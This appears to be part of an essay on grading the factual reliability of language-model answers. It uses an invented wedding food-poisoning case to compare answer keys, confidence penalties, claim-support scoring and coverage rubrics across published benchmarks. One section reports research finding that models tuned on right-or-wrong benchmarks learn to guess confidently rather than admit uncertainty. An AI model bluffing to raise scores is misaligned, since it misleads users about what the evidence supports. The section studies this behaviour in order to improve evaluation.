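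FactForm gives credit to many correct answers that a key has missed, but it would still give answer B a low score. Its form gives 0.25 to responses that offer several candidates without choosing one. The form counts for 90% of the final score and the model's overall impression for the other 10%, so B could earn at most 0.325. Answer A would match the key and earn at least 0.9. This penalty is reasonable for a question with one established answer, but for the inspector's question it penalises the only answer that reports the evidence correctly. Feng and colleagues designed and tested FactForm for short factual questions, so the mistake would be applying it to a question like hers.

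### The reward for guessing

The third premise is that scoring only correct answers rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure.

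The most common way to grade answers gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which an admission of ignorance may score less than a fair answer with invented details. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks that dominate public rankings don't reward abstaining either.

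Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score of an answer is then:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so the penalty makes it worthwhile to answer exactly when the model meets the target. Answer A has a probability of 0.75 of naming the right dish:

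| Confidence target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of A | Score of E (abstains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.5 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A is better than no answer at a target of 0.5, which might suit the inspector's decision about the leftovers, but worse than no answer at 0.9, which might suit a prosecution.

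A model that guesses on an exam misleads nobody if the instructions say "make your best guess", which sets a confidence target of zero. But a person who asks a model about a food-poisoning outbreak hasn't agreed to those rules. Kalai and colleagues argue that when developers tune models to do well on such exams, the models also guess in ordinary use.

### Counting abstentions separately

SimpleQA avoids part of the problem by giving abstentions their own grade. The results for two models from 2024 show why this is useful. The last column is calculated from the published grades, with one point subtracted for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 0.5.

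| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o gave more correct answers but also far more wrong ones, and subtracting one point per error reverses the ranking. In a starker case from *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each gave responses consistent with the facts for 38.8% of questions, but one invented its answer for 58.67% of questions, while the other, which abstained more often, did so for 30%.

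Recording abstentions separately helps only if the main score takes them into account. SimpleQA's F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this score can still reward guessing. One more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model at 38.4 would gain from any guess with better than about one chance in five. Wei and colleagues therefore also describe a version with a fixed penalty for errors, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) includes such a penalty in its main index.

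The objection is right that a benchmark can keep one correct answer per question and stop rewarding guesses. But such a benchmark still has no category for answer B, which is neither a guess nor an abstention. With a target of 0.9, B would lose nine points if the grader marked it incorrect, or score 0, the same as E, if the grader treated it as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy" that leaves out hedging, among other things.

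The paper's own aim is for a model to give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, and that favours B. If the documents are accurate, the cause must be the chicken salad or the rice, so B meets any confidence target the inspector might set. Confidence targets suit open-ended questions well, but B earns no credit because the answer key accepts only one dish.

### Cheap, repeatable and perhaps predictive

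Testers may still prefer single-answer tests because they are quick to run and easy to grade. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two model graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 short answers. If scores on such tests rose and fell with wider reliability, testers could use them as a proxy for it, even if the scores didn't explain it.

Agreement between graders depends on the questions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that regrading with a different model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite longer and more varied replies. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers tasks with several legitimate outputs. It proves that if a tester scores each model by exact match with one of those outputs drawn at random, the scores from two independent runs cannot correlate perfectly. The proof does not establish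 how large the discrepancy will be.

A consistent grader can also give a model a stable score even if the model's answers change when questions are reworded. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median of 21 models answered 49.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, but only 18.5% correctly under every rewording. The usual score is therefore a poor guide to how often users who phrase a question differently would get an equally good answer.

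OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) acknowledges that when the test appeared, it was unknown whether short-answer scores predict anything broader. Later data are mixed. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models for the same 3,000 facts, both one at a time and in groups of five within a longer request. In nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of facts. Most models were right only 30% to 50% of the time, so unrelated answers would have agreed for roughly 50% to 58% of facts. The observed agreement was higher, which means the short answers do carry information about the long ones.

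Much of the agreement, however, came from facts that the models got wrong both times. The models were usually more accurate on the short questions, and in the long responses accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. A tester who relied on the short questions would overestimate how accurate these models are in longer answers. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the leading models of 2026.

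The FACTS Leaderboard allows a more relevant comparison because it tests both whether models recall single facts and whether a supplied document supports their answers. Across the 15 models in the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.28, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

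*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method that estimates missing benchmark scores from two underlying factors, and examines how its accuracy varies across 133 target benchmarks. If two factors account for much of the variation in scores, a tester can save money by running fewer tests. But a predictable set of benchmarks can still leave out a property altogether, and then running fewer of them won't show how a model performs on that property.

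The strength of a correlation also depends on what the tester measures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 20 models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their ability to tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of AI systems at work. The correlation was 0.71 when the second score combined success on safe and unsafe records. It fell to 0.16 when the score counted only how many safe records the model correctly recognised as safe, so exam results were a poor guide to how often a model raised false alarms. Something similar could easily happen with trustworthiness, where general ability may help a model find the most likely cause without making it mention the second most likely one more often. None of these studies measured how often models give warranted answers to open-ended questions, so the correlation a tester would need remains unknown.

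### Putting the warranted answer in the key

These objections narrow the case against answer keys to questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Unfamiliar documents can prevent answers from memory, better graders can accept paraphrases and correct some faulty keys, and a penalty for wrong answers can remove the reward for guessing. When the evidence is accurate and settles the question, the answer it supports is also the true one, and a good matching program will recognise it. If the documents leave more than one answer possible, however, the key still records the one that turned out to be true. A model that has only the documents can match that key only by claiming more than they justify.

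A benchmark's answer key could instead read "the chicken salad or the rice, and the chicken salad is more likely", in which case B would match and A would not. The grading guidance that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend allows such a key, because its writers describe what counts as correct, partially correct and incorrect for each question. Someone would first have to work out what the documents support, which is easy for an invented wedding and much harder for a real investigation.

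Even with the better key, a single right-or-wrong mark would leave out most of what a developer needs to know. A, C, D and E would all be marked wrong, but a model that gives answers like A needs to be more cautious, while one that gives answers like E needs to commit to more.

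## Whether the evidence supports each statement

Even with the improved answer key, a grader would mark D wrong, although four of its five statements are accurate. To find the error, the grader can instead compare each statement with the documents. This is the most common way to measure support, which means whether the evidence gives sufficient grounds for a statement.

### From a response to a score

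Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, call the method "decompose-then-verify". It usually has five steps.

1. A language model splits the response into separate statements. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) asks that each one express a single indivisible fact, keep the meaning of the original, be checkable, and make sense on its own.
2. The model rewrites any statement that depends on its surroundings. If answer D contains "It opened at nine", the rewritten version is "The buffet at the wedding opened at nine".
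3. A search program finds the passages that bear on the statement. With three short documents, the grader can simply read them all.
4. A model judges whether those passages support the statement. The usual categories come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.
5. A program calculates the share of statements that have support:

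support share = supported statements ÷ all statements

Some graders also recognise partial support and give half credit for it:

support share with half credit = (supported + ½ × partly supported) ÷ all statements

The table below shows the scores for the four wedding answers that name a possible cause. The last column assumes that a grader treats "the chicken salad" as partly supported, because the survey favours it.

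| Answer | Statements | Supported | Support share | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the chicken salad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: the chicken salad or the rice, the first likelier | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: something on the buffet | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D: the chicken salad, with four background facts | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

D reaches the same conclusion as A and scores 0.8 only because of its background facts. B and C tie for the highest score. C says the cause was something on the buffet, which is true, so a grader that only looks for unsupported statements will find no fault in it, even though C fails to exclude two dishes that the laboratory cleared. Checking support alone therefore can't distinguish B, the warranted answer, from C, the vague one.

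E's score depends on which statements the grader counts. If "No conclusion is possible" counts as a statement about the documents, it is wrong, because the documents rule out fourteen dishes, and E gets 0. If the grader extracts only statements about the food, it has nothing to check, and E's score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Evaluators can choose whether to allow half credit. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) allows none, so that every statement is either right or wrong. Its grader compares statements with a stored answer instead of documents, but the same reasoning applies here. The documents support the claim that the chicken salad is the more likely cause. That claim isn't in A, so half credit would reward A for a more careful statement than the one it contains.

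### From FActScore to FACTS

The method became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can raise such a score by writing less.

SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, is meant to correct for this. The tester chooses a number K of supported facts that a good response should contain. SAFE divides the number of supported facts by K, with a maximum of 1, and combines the result with the support share in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low. With K set at 5, B would score 0.57 and C 0.33, so the two no longer tie. But D would score 0.8 and come first, unless SAFE's relevance check removed the background facts. Counting facts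 favors longer answers, which don't necessarily narrow the possible causes further.

Developers also need human judgements to test their graders against. RAGTruth, a dataset published in 2024, contains nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from supplied material. Annotators marked the exact words that were wrong, and recorded whether they conflicted with the source or added something it didn't contain, and whether the error was evident or subtle. In the wedding case, "The laboratory found germs in the smoked salmon" is a conflict, and "The rice had been standing since noon" is an addition. Answer A doesn't fit either category well. It names a dish that was on the buffet, and nothing in the documents contradicts it, so an annotator looking for invented details could easily miss it.

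FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind launched in 2024, uses a stricter rule than the support share. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, an updated version in the later FACTS suite has replaced it. Cheng and colleagues explain that a response passes the updated version only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. A single unsupported claim would therefore make D fail along with A. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the responses, and the score is the average of their two pass rates.

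The same judges disqualify responses that are too vague to help. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the judges still count the response as inaccurate because it gives no reason. The rule would probably disqualify an answer like "something they ate". C is harder to judge because it excludes the twelve dinner dishes but should have excluded two more, and a yes-or-no check can't record that omission.

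Among the 15 models in the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Grounding score, 74.2%, and OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest, 29.3%. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced that the newer Gemini 3 Pro led the suite overall and made far fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory or by web search. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on Grounding, about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026, the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the Grounding leaderboard with 76.17%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

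Another approach combines several imperfect measures. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, collected human ratings of responses and trained a program to weight word overlap, similarity of meaning, a model's verdict and other measures to match the ratings. On long answers to questions, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.659 for the best single measure to 0.795 for the combined measure. On summaries of conversations, it rose only from 0.578 to 0.581. Each kind of task had only about 100 rated responses, so the larger gain needs confirming. For the questions, the raters also compared responses with reference answers, so any gaps in those answers also affect the combined measure.

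The summaries offer some evidence for checking point by point. Malin and colleagues had a model rate each point of a summary on a five-point scale, then averaged the ratings. These averages had a correlation of 0.465 with human ratings, compared with 0.164 for a single rating of the whole summary. The humans had also rated point by point, which probably favoured the averaged ratings.

### How the splitting changes the score

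Two grading methods can agree about every fact in a response and still give it different scores, because they split it differently. Liu and colleagues use a short text which states that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, not counting its overseas departments. Suppose the evidence supports everything except the year. VeriScore, an earlier method, keeps qualifications attached to their statements, so it counts two statements, one of them faulty, and gives a score of 0.5. TriQua counts each core statement and each qualification separately, which makes four units with one fault and a score of 0.75.

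The number of statements can also vary widely between extraction methods. VeriScore extracted 10,686 statements from 200 long responses, while a method that cuts text into subject, relation and object extracted 5,198 from the same responses. One of the two judge models rated about 7% of the second method's statements as not following from the original text, compared with 3% of VeriScore's.

The choice of method matters less on simpler material. Liu and colleagues compared three methods on 157 biographies whose facts people had checked. With their main model, the scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.082 for TriQua, 0.085 for the subject-relation-object method and 0.090 for VeriScore. Biographies consist largely of names, dates and jobs, which are easier to separate than the parts of an explanation of why guests fell ill.

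Outright mistakes in splitting responses into statements seem to be rare. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted statements. One misreported the response, 13 made no sense without their context, and the splitting had missed three others. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, and correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. How finely a grader splits has a larger effect. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) ranks one method last because it split too coarsely, even though its statements were true to the text and covered it well.

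*CREDENCE* (2026) cites work which found that the best level of detail depends on the model that does the checking. For short claims, a capable model may do better without any splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting gave no consistent gain in accuracy and cost two to four times as much. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with 2026 models on a collection of short but difficult claims. Checking each claim whole gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 81.1 for the weakest splitting method. When a claim was split, one wrongly rejected piece was enough for the whole claim to be rejected.

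Splitting claims into fixed parts does more harm. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part separately. One small model's accuracy on FEVER, a well-known set of short factual claims, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. It recovered to 78.7% when the model reassessed the passages it had found against the full claim.

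Dey and Collomosse also measured how often the cited passage entailed a claim that the model had called supported. It did so for 49.7% of these claims when the model judged claims directly and 59.3% after the repaired splitting. Direct judging was more accurate but gave worse evidence. An inspector who must show colleagues why she blamed the buffet may accept some loss of accuracy for better evidence.

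### Inferences, common knowledge and conflicting sources

None of the wedding documents alone states that the cause was the chicken salad or the rice; that conclusion requires both the guest list and the laboratory report. A grader that compares each statement with only the best-matching passage would reject it. B, the warranted answer, would then score 0.5 and rank third, behind C at 1.0 and D at 0.8. B's score of 1.0 in the table assumes a grader that can combine evidence from two documents.

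FACTS largely avoids this difficulty. Cheng and colleagues report that its prompt writers were told to avoid requests that need mathematical or logical reasoning, so a high Grounding score is only weak evidence that a model draws sound conclusions from several documents.

A grader can also combine passages that don't belong together. If the laboratory had tested leftovers from a different wedding, each half of the argument would have a source, but the conclusion would still be unsupported. Dey and Collomosse call this error "aggregation" and address it with a final check of the whole claim against short windows of text.

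Common knowledge needs an exemption, or a grader would demand a source for the statement that food can carry germs. FACTS exempts claims that do not require grounding, but it is hard to decide which claims qualify. The epidemiologist's knowledge about warm rice might pass as common knowledge, yet it makes the two dishes equally likely, so exempting it would allow a premise that changes the answer. A workable rule is to exempt background knowledge only when the conclusion would be the same without it. Otherwise, the response should state that it relies on something outside the documents.

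Sources can also disagree. Suppose a second laboratory finds germs in the potato salad that the first one cleared. A grader that stops at the first supporting passage could approve "The potato salad was safe" in one response and "The potato salad was contaminated" in another. Dey and Collomosse's final check looks for the strongest contradiction as well as the strongest support, and can withdraw a verdict of "supported" if the contradiction is strong enough. This prevents a false pass, but the inspector still doesn't know which laboratory to believe. Without more evidence, the two reports together support only the statement that the laboratories disagree.

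### True statements that mislead and trivial ones that pay

A response might state that all the sick guests had eaten from the buffet, that the buffet included chicken salad, and that the laboratory did not clear the chicken salad. All three statements are true, so the support share is 1.0. Most readers would conclude that the chicken salad made the guests sick, but the buffet also included rice, which the laboratory did not clear either.

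Dey and Collomosse call a passage an "undercutter" if it seems to support a claim but no longer does once the missing context is supplied. They acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem. A grader could add the conclusion that an ordinary reader would draw to the list of statements to check, much as Forethought's "pedantic mode" would. In this example, that conclusion would fail. Finding out what the response omitted requires a separate measure of coverage.

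Question-answering systems can give answers that are well supported by the retrieved text but leave out much of the key information. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on simulated company emails. Across four datasets, a judge's average scores for whether the retrieved emails supported the answers ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. The scores for how much of the reference answer's key information the answers included ranged from 0.41 to 0.67.

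Trivial statements cause the opposite problem, because they raise a score without helping the reader. If D contained 19 background facts instead of four, its support share would be 0.95, but its conclusion would still be unsupported. Splitting can create such statements, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives "2025 is a date" as an example. Repetition has a similar effect, so TriQua counts each repeated unit only once.

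A better safeguard is to judge relevance separately. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts statements into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and counts only the first group as supported. If a grader labelled the background facts irrelevant, D's score would drop from 0.8 to 0, the same as A's. The score then depends heavily on what the grader considers relevant. The time the buffet opened is trivial if the question is which dish was to blame, but it matters if the next question is how long the rice was left out.

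### Tracing a conclusion back through its reasoning

A list of statements doesn't record which ones depend on which, so it can't show where an argument fails. *LogicScore* (2026) addresses this by testing whether a response's statements form a complete path to its answer. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces each step of a model's written reasoning back towards the material the reasoning started from, without needing a reference answer.

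First, a program splits the reasoning into steps, with the question and case details as the starting point. A language model then labels how small sets of earlier steps relate to each later step. "Entailment" means that the later step must follow, and "implied" means that the earlier steps make it a plausible explanation. The other two labels are "neutral" and "contradiction". The program discards the neutral links and keeps "implied" links only between steps that are close together in the text.

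An ordinary program makes the final decision by searching backwards from each step. It needs to find only one set of premises that supports the step, but every premise in that set must itself lead back to the starting material. A step that passes is "supported". A step is "unsupported" if it has apparent premises but at least one of them leads nowhere, and an "orphan" if it has no usable premises at all. Applied to reasoning that ends in answer A, the search might give these results:

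| Step | Depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question and the three documents | | Starting point |
| 2. The cause was one of the four buffet dishes | Step 1 | Supported |
| 3. The laboratory cleared the salmon and the potato salad | Step 1 | Supported |
| 4. The cause was the chicken salad or the rice | Steps 2 and 3 | Supported |
| 5. The kitchen kept the rice hot all evening | Nothing | Orphan |
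| 6. The cause was the chicken salad | Steps 4 and 5 | Unsupported |

The table shows that the reasoning is sound as far as step 4, the first half of answer B, and that answer A goes wrong by relying on an invented fact about the rice. The inspector couldn't learn any of this from the support share for the same five steps, which is 0.6.

Kohli and colleagues tested the method on UroReason, a dataset they built from 40 real cases in children's urology. For each case, a small model recommended what to do next and explained why, and two physicians labelled the 305 steps of its reasoning. When four open models judged the steps directly, they accepted at least 95% of the sound ones but caught only 4% to 23% of the problematic ones. When the same models only labelled the links, the search caught 51% to 64% of the problematic steps but accepted only 52% to 59% of the sound ones.

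Kohli and colleagues combine the two rates into a balanced score by taking their harmonic mean. Tossing a coin for each step would score about 0.5. The search scored between 0.549 and 0.577, while GPT-5.4-mini, judging directly, scored 0.568. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the best direct judge scored 0.724 and the best version of the search scored 0.676. The method corrects the tendency to accept nearly everything, but it is not yet accurate enough to approve or reject answers on its own. It is more useful for showing a human reader which steps to examine.

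Orphans made up 38% to 46% of the medical steps, while unsupported steps made up only 6% to 10%. Kohli and colleagues note that an orphan isn't necessarily false. Some may rest on ordinary medical knowledge that the model never wrote down, which would be another case of the common-knowledge problem. The search doesn't check facts against outside sources, so an error in the case notes can pass through every later step.

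The physicians' labels included "hedging/inconclusive", and Kohli and colleagues counted those steps as problematic, along with the incorrect and partly true ones. That is a cautious choice in medicine, where an inconclusive statement can mislead, but it is a problem for questions like the inspector's. Answer B is inconclusive because the evidence is inconclusive. A test of whether answers are warranted would have to separate hedges that the evidence justifies from hedges that it doesn't.

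## Whether the answer leaves out evidence or live alternatives

A grader who checks support starts from the statements in a response, so the check doesn't reveal what is missing. None of the five statements in Answer D mentions the rice. Answer D lacks coverage, which is how much of the relevant evidence and how many of the still-possible answers a response takes into account. To measure coverage, the grader has to start from the documents and look for each important point in the response.

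D leaves out the rice, a live alternative (a candidate that the evidence hasn't ruled out). It also leaves out that the laboratory cleared two of the four buffet dishes but not the rice, which counts against its certainty about the chicken salad. A response can leave out evidence without leaving out an alternative, or the reverse. "It was the chicken salad or the rice" names both live alternatives but leaves out the survey. Another response might report the cook's doubts about blaming the chicken salad but name no other dish.

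### The requirement of total evidence

Philosophers of science have a rule against this kind of selection, called the "Requirement of Total Evidence." Under this rule, a scientist's degree of belief should rest on all the relevant evidence available at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces the rule to a book Carnap published in 1950.

*Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (Hempel, 1968) gives an example of what can go wrong without the rule. Jones has a malaria infection, and in the example 90% of infected people develop the disease. He also carries one copy of the sickle haemoglobin gene, which protects against malaria, and 95% of carriers do not develop it. The infection is grounds for arguing that Jones will probably fall ill, and the gene is grounds for arguing that he probably won't. Both arguments have true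 premises that strongly support their conclusions, so a grader who checked only one of them could easily pass it.

Taking all the evidence together, Jones has a 5% chance of falling ill, because 95% of infected people who carry the gene stay well. Carriers have the same chance whether or not they are infected, so an answer that cites only the gene gives the right probability, while one that cites only the infection is badly wrong. An answer has to take account of a fact if ignoring it would change the conclusion, but it doesn't have to mention every fact. For example, Answer B names none of the three wedding documents, but justifying it requires all three.

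Hempel thought it hopelessly complex to calculate a probability from everything a person knows. A tester avoids most of this difficulty by supplying a fixed set of documents. Hempel also applied the rule only to deciding what to believe, not to judging how well facts explain an event that we already know happened. The inspector is deciding what to believe, because she knows that the guests fell ill but not which dish made them ill.

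A response can also be selective within a single document. Secular Frontier's *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* (2016) describes a mistake that the philosopher Paul Draper finds in some arguments for the existence of God. A person cites a general fact that favours their view and ignores more specific facts on the same topic that favour the rival view. Suppose the wedding survey showed that most of the sick guests had eaten the chicken salad, but that nearly all the sick guests who had eaten only one of the two dishes had eaten the rice. A response that reported only the general pattern would be accurate and would use the right document, but it would omit the evidence pointing to the rice. A grader therefore needs to check for particular findings, not just whether the response mentions each document.

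### Scoring a list of required points

The usual method is to list the points that a good response must contain and calculate the share that it does contain, which testers call recall:

coverage = required points in the response ÷ all required points

Here is one possible list for the inspector's question. It includes what each answer implies as well as what it states, so "the chicken salad" is taken to rule out the other fifteen dishes.

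| Required point | A and D | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes the twelve dinner dishes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Excludes the smoked salmon and the potato salad | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps the chicken salad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the rice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Puts the chicken salad ahead of the rice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

B correctly scores highest, but E gets 0.4 for keeping two dishes that it never considered. If a response had to name both live dishes to earn those points, E would score 0 and C only 0.2. All five points also count equally, so A and D lose just one point for the omission that makes their conclusion unwarranted.

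A food-safety expert could write a rubric like those in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. The expert might award 5 points for naming the rice as a possible cause, 3 for ranking the chicken salad first and 2 for excluding the dishes that the laboratory cleared, and deduct 4 for presenting one dish as certain. B would earn all 10 points, while A and D would earn 1 each. These scores are closer to what the inspector needs, but they depend on the weights the expert chooses.

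How many points an answer must include also depends on the question. If someone asks for three cities, any three will do, but the inspector needs both candidates that remain possible.

### Partial answers and answers with extras

A single mark for correctness hides whether a response left something out or added something. Yotkova and colleagues separate these cases in a taxonomy of eight classes. Exact, equivalent and alternative-correct answers share the top place. An alternative-correct answer differs from the reference but is equally valid, like a different set of three cities. Below these come, in order:

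- overinclusive-valid answers, which contain everything required plus accurate extras
- partial answers, which omit something required
- overinclusive-invalid answers, which add something false or unsupported to a correct answer
- invalid answers and, at or below their level, contradictory ones.

In this order, omission ranks below accurate padding but above invention. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that an application may need to rank neighbouring classes differently.

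When people sorted answers from three older models into these classes, the models differed greatly in how often they left things out. On about 1,000 questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 251 partial answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 37. GPT-4o added valid extras in 213 answers, and Gemini did so in 114.

Automatic measures often handle omissions badly. Yotkova and colleagues' method ranked a complete answer with valid extras above a partial one in only 16% of pairs. It gives most weight to whether the reference answer implies the response, and a reference answer usually implies a shortened version of itself but not any new details. Three of the five established measures they tested also scored the partial answer higher in most pairs. The new method also gave low scores to correct alternative answers, because it compares every response with a single reference. GPT-4o's alternative answers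 averaged 0.32, slightly below the 0.36 for its partial answers.

Dropping Lisbon from "Rome, Oslo and Lisbon" makes a reply claim less, but dropping the rice from the inspector's answer, "the chicken salad or the rice", makes it claim more, because the reply now implies that the rice was safe. A method based on implication would treat A as the reference answer with something added, although a reader would say that A had left something out. A grader therefore needs to know whether the required items are joined by "and" or by "or". D is harder still to classify because it leaves out the rice and also adds background facts. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can combine several faults but that their scheme assigns only one class.

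### Requiring every finding

Benchmarks for harder questions also use lists of required points. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) contains 50 open-ended questions based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. An AI agent, a model that can run code and use other tools, receives a study's data but not the published article. One question asks how cytokines, a group of signalling proteins, change in ageing muscle. According to the reference answer, IL6 increases in several types of cell and IGF1 decreases in fibroblasts.

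A model judge splits the reference answer into separate facts and marks each one as present, partial, missing or incorrect in the response. All facts carry equal weight. A response gets the top score of 5 only if every fact is present and nothing contradicts the reference. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the seven models in the main comparison, averaged 2.58, though much stronger models have since appeared.

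Extra findings that do not conflict with the reference answer do not affect the score. This is sensible, because an agent that explores real data may discover something true that the study did not report. But the judge checks for contradictions only with the reference answer, so an invented finding on another subject is not penalized either. Coverage scores of this kind need a separate check that the findings are supported.

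Panigrahi and colleagues instruct the judge to mark a fact as only partial if the response uses hedges such as "likely", or lists plausible options without citing the data. They want to catch agents that recite textbook biology instead of analysing the dataset. Even if the reference answer included both dishes, the words "or" and "likelier" in answer B could lead a judge to mark all its points as partial, which would limit it to a score of 2. B would have a better chance if it cited the laboratory report and the survey's three-to-one result, but a strict judge might still object to "likelier".

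### Partial credit for part of the explanation

*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) awards credit for each point instead. Its 481 questions concern 214 long documents, mainly technical incident reports and little-known literary works, in which the relevant passages can be hundreds of pages apart. Three model judges score each response against a rubric, and the final score is the average of the three.

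One question compares two episodes in a very long novel where missing letters make an innocent person look guilty. In one, an aunt burns letters that would have cleared Jack Tanerton. In the other, people doubt that Mamie Lee is married until her husband returns with the marriage certificate and explains why she never heard from him. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained both episodes and scored 96.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 included parts of Jack's story but left out most of Mamie's, and scored 45.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus blended the two episodes into one general misunderstanding and scored 36.7%. Right-or-wrong grading would give GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.7-Plus the same mark.

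Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 75.3%. The 18 systems averaged about 53% or 54% on questions about what caused an outcome, compared with 70% on questions about what satisfied several conditions. Causal questions are closest to the inspector's. Chen and colleagues report that models often list plausible causes without explaining how they fit together.

These scores may overstate how much a model includes in ordinary use, because every model was told to "include every specific detail from the text", an instruction few users would give. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction can encourage wordy answers.

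### Who decides what a response had to mention

Every coverage score depends on someone's list of what an answer should include. An epidemiologist might require an answer to discuss how long the rice had stood, while a microbiologist might require it to discuss the laboratory's methods. If either of them writes the rubric alone, the score partly measures how closely the answer matches that person's interests.

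HeurekaBench takes its reference answers from the findings reported in each study. Panigrahi and colleagues extracted ten candidate findings from each of 22 papers, and reviewers ran code to see which ones they could reproduce from the data. They kept 41. This is good evidence that the required findings follow from the data, but it doesn't show that the papers included every important finding.

Chen and colleagues go further towards letting the evidence determine the list. They find connected passages in a document first, and only then write the question and rubric. Each candidate question then has to pass nine checks:

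| Possible fault | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| Unsupported reference answer | The source supports every fact in the rubric |
| Unnecessary clues | Removing any required clue leaves the answer unsettled |
| A shortcut | No single statement replaces the chain of reasoning |
| Answer known beforehand | Models without the document cannot recover the core of the answer |
| Padding in the rubric | Models with all the evidence agree on a core, and other facts are dropped |
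| Clues too close together | The clues are far enough apart in the document |
| One clue is enough | No clue reveals the core by itself |
| Unanswerable question | Models that receive all the clues can recover the core |
| Irrelevant facts | Only relevant facts remain, and there are at least two |

Only 481 of 3,506 candidates survived these checks and a further review by people. The check for answers known beforehand alone rejected 38%.

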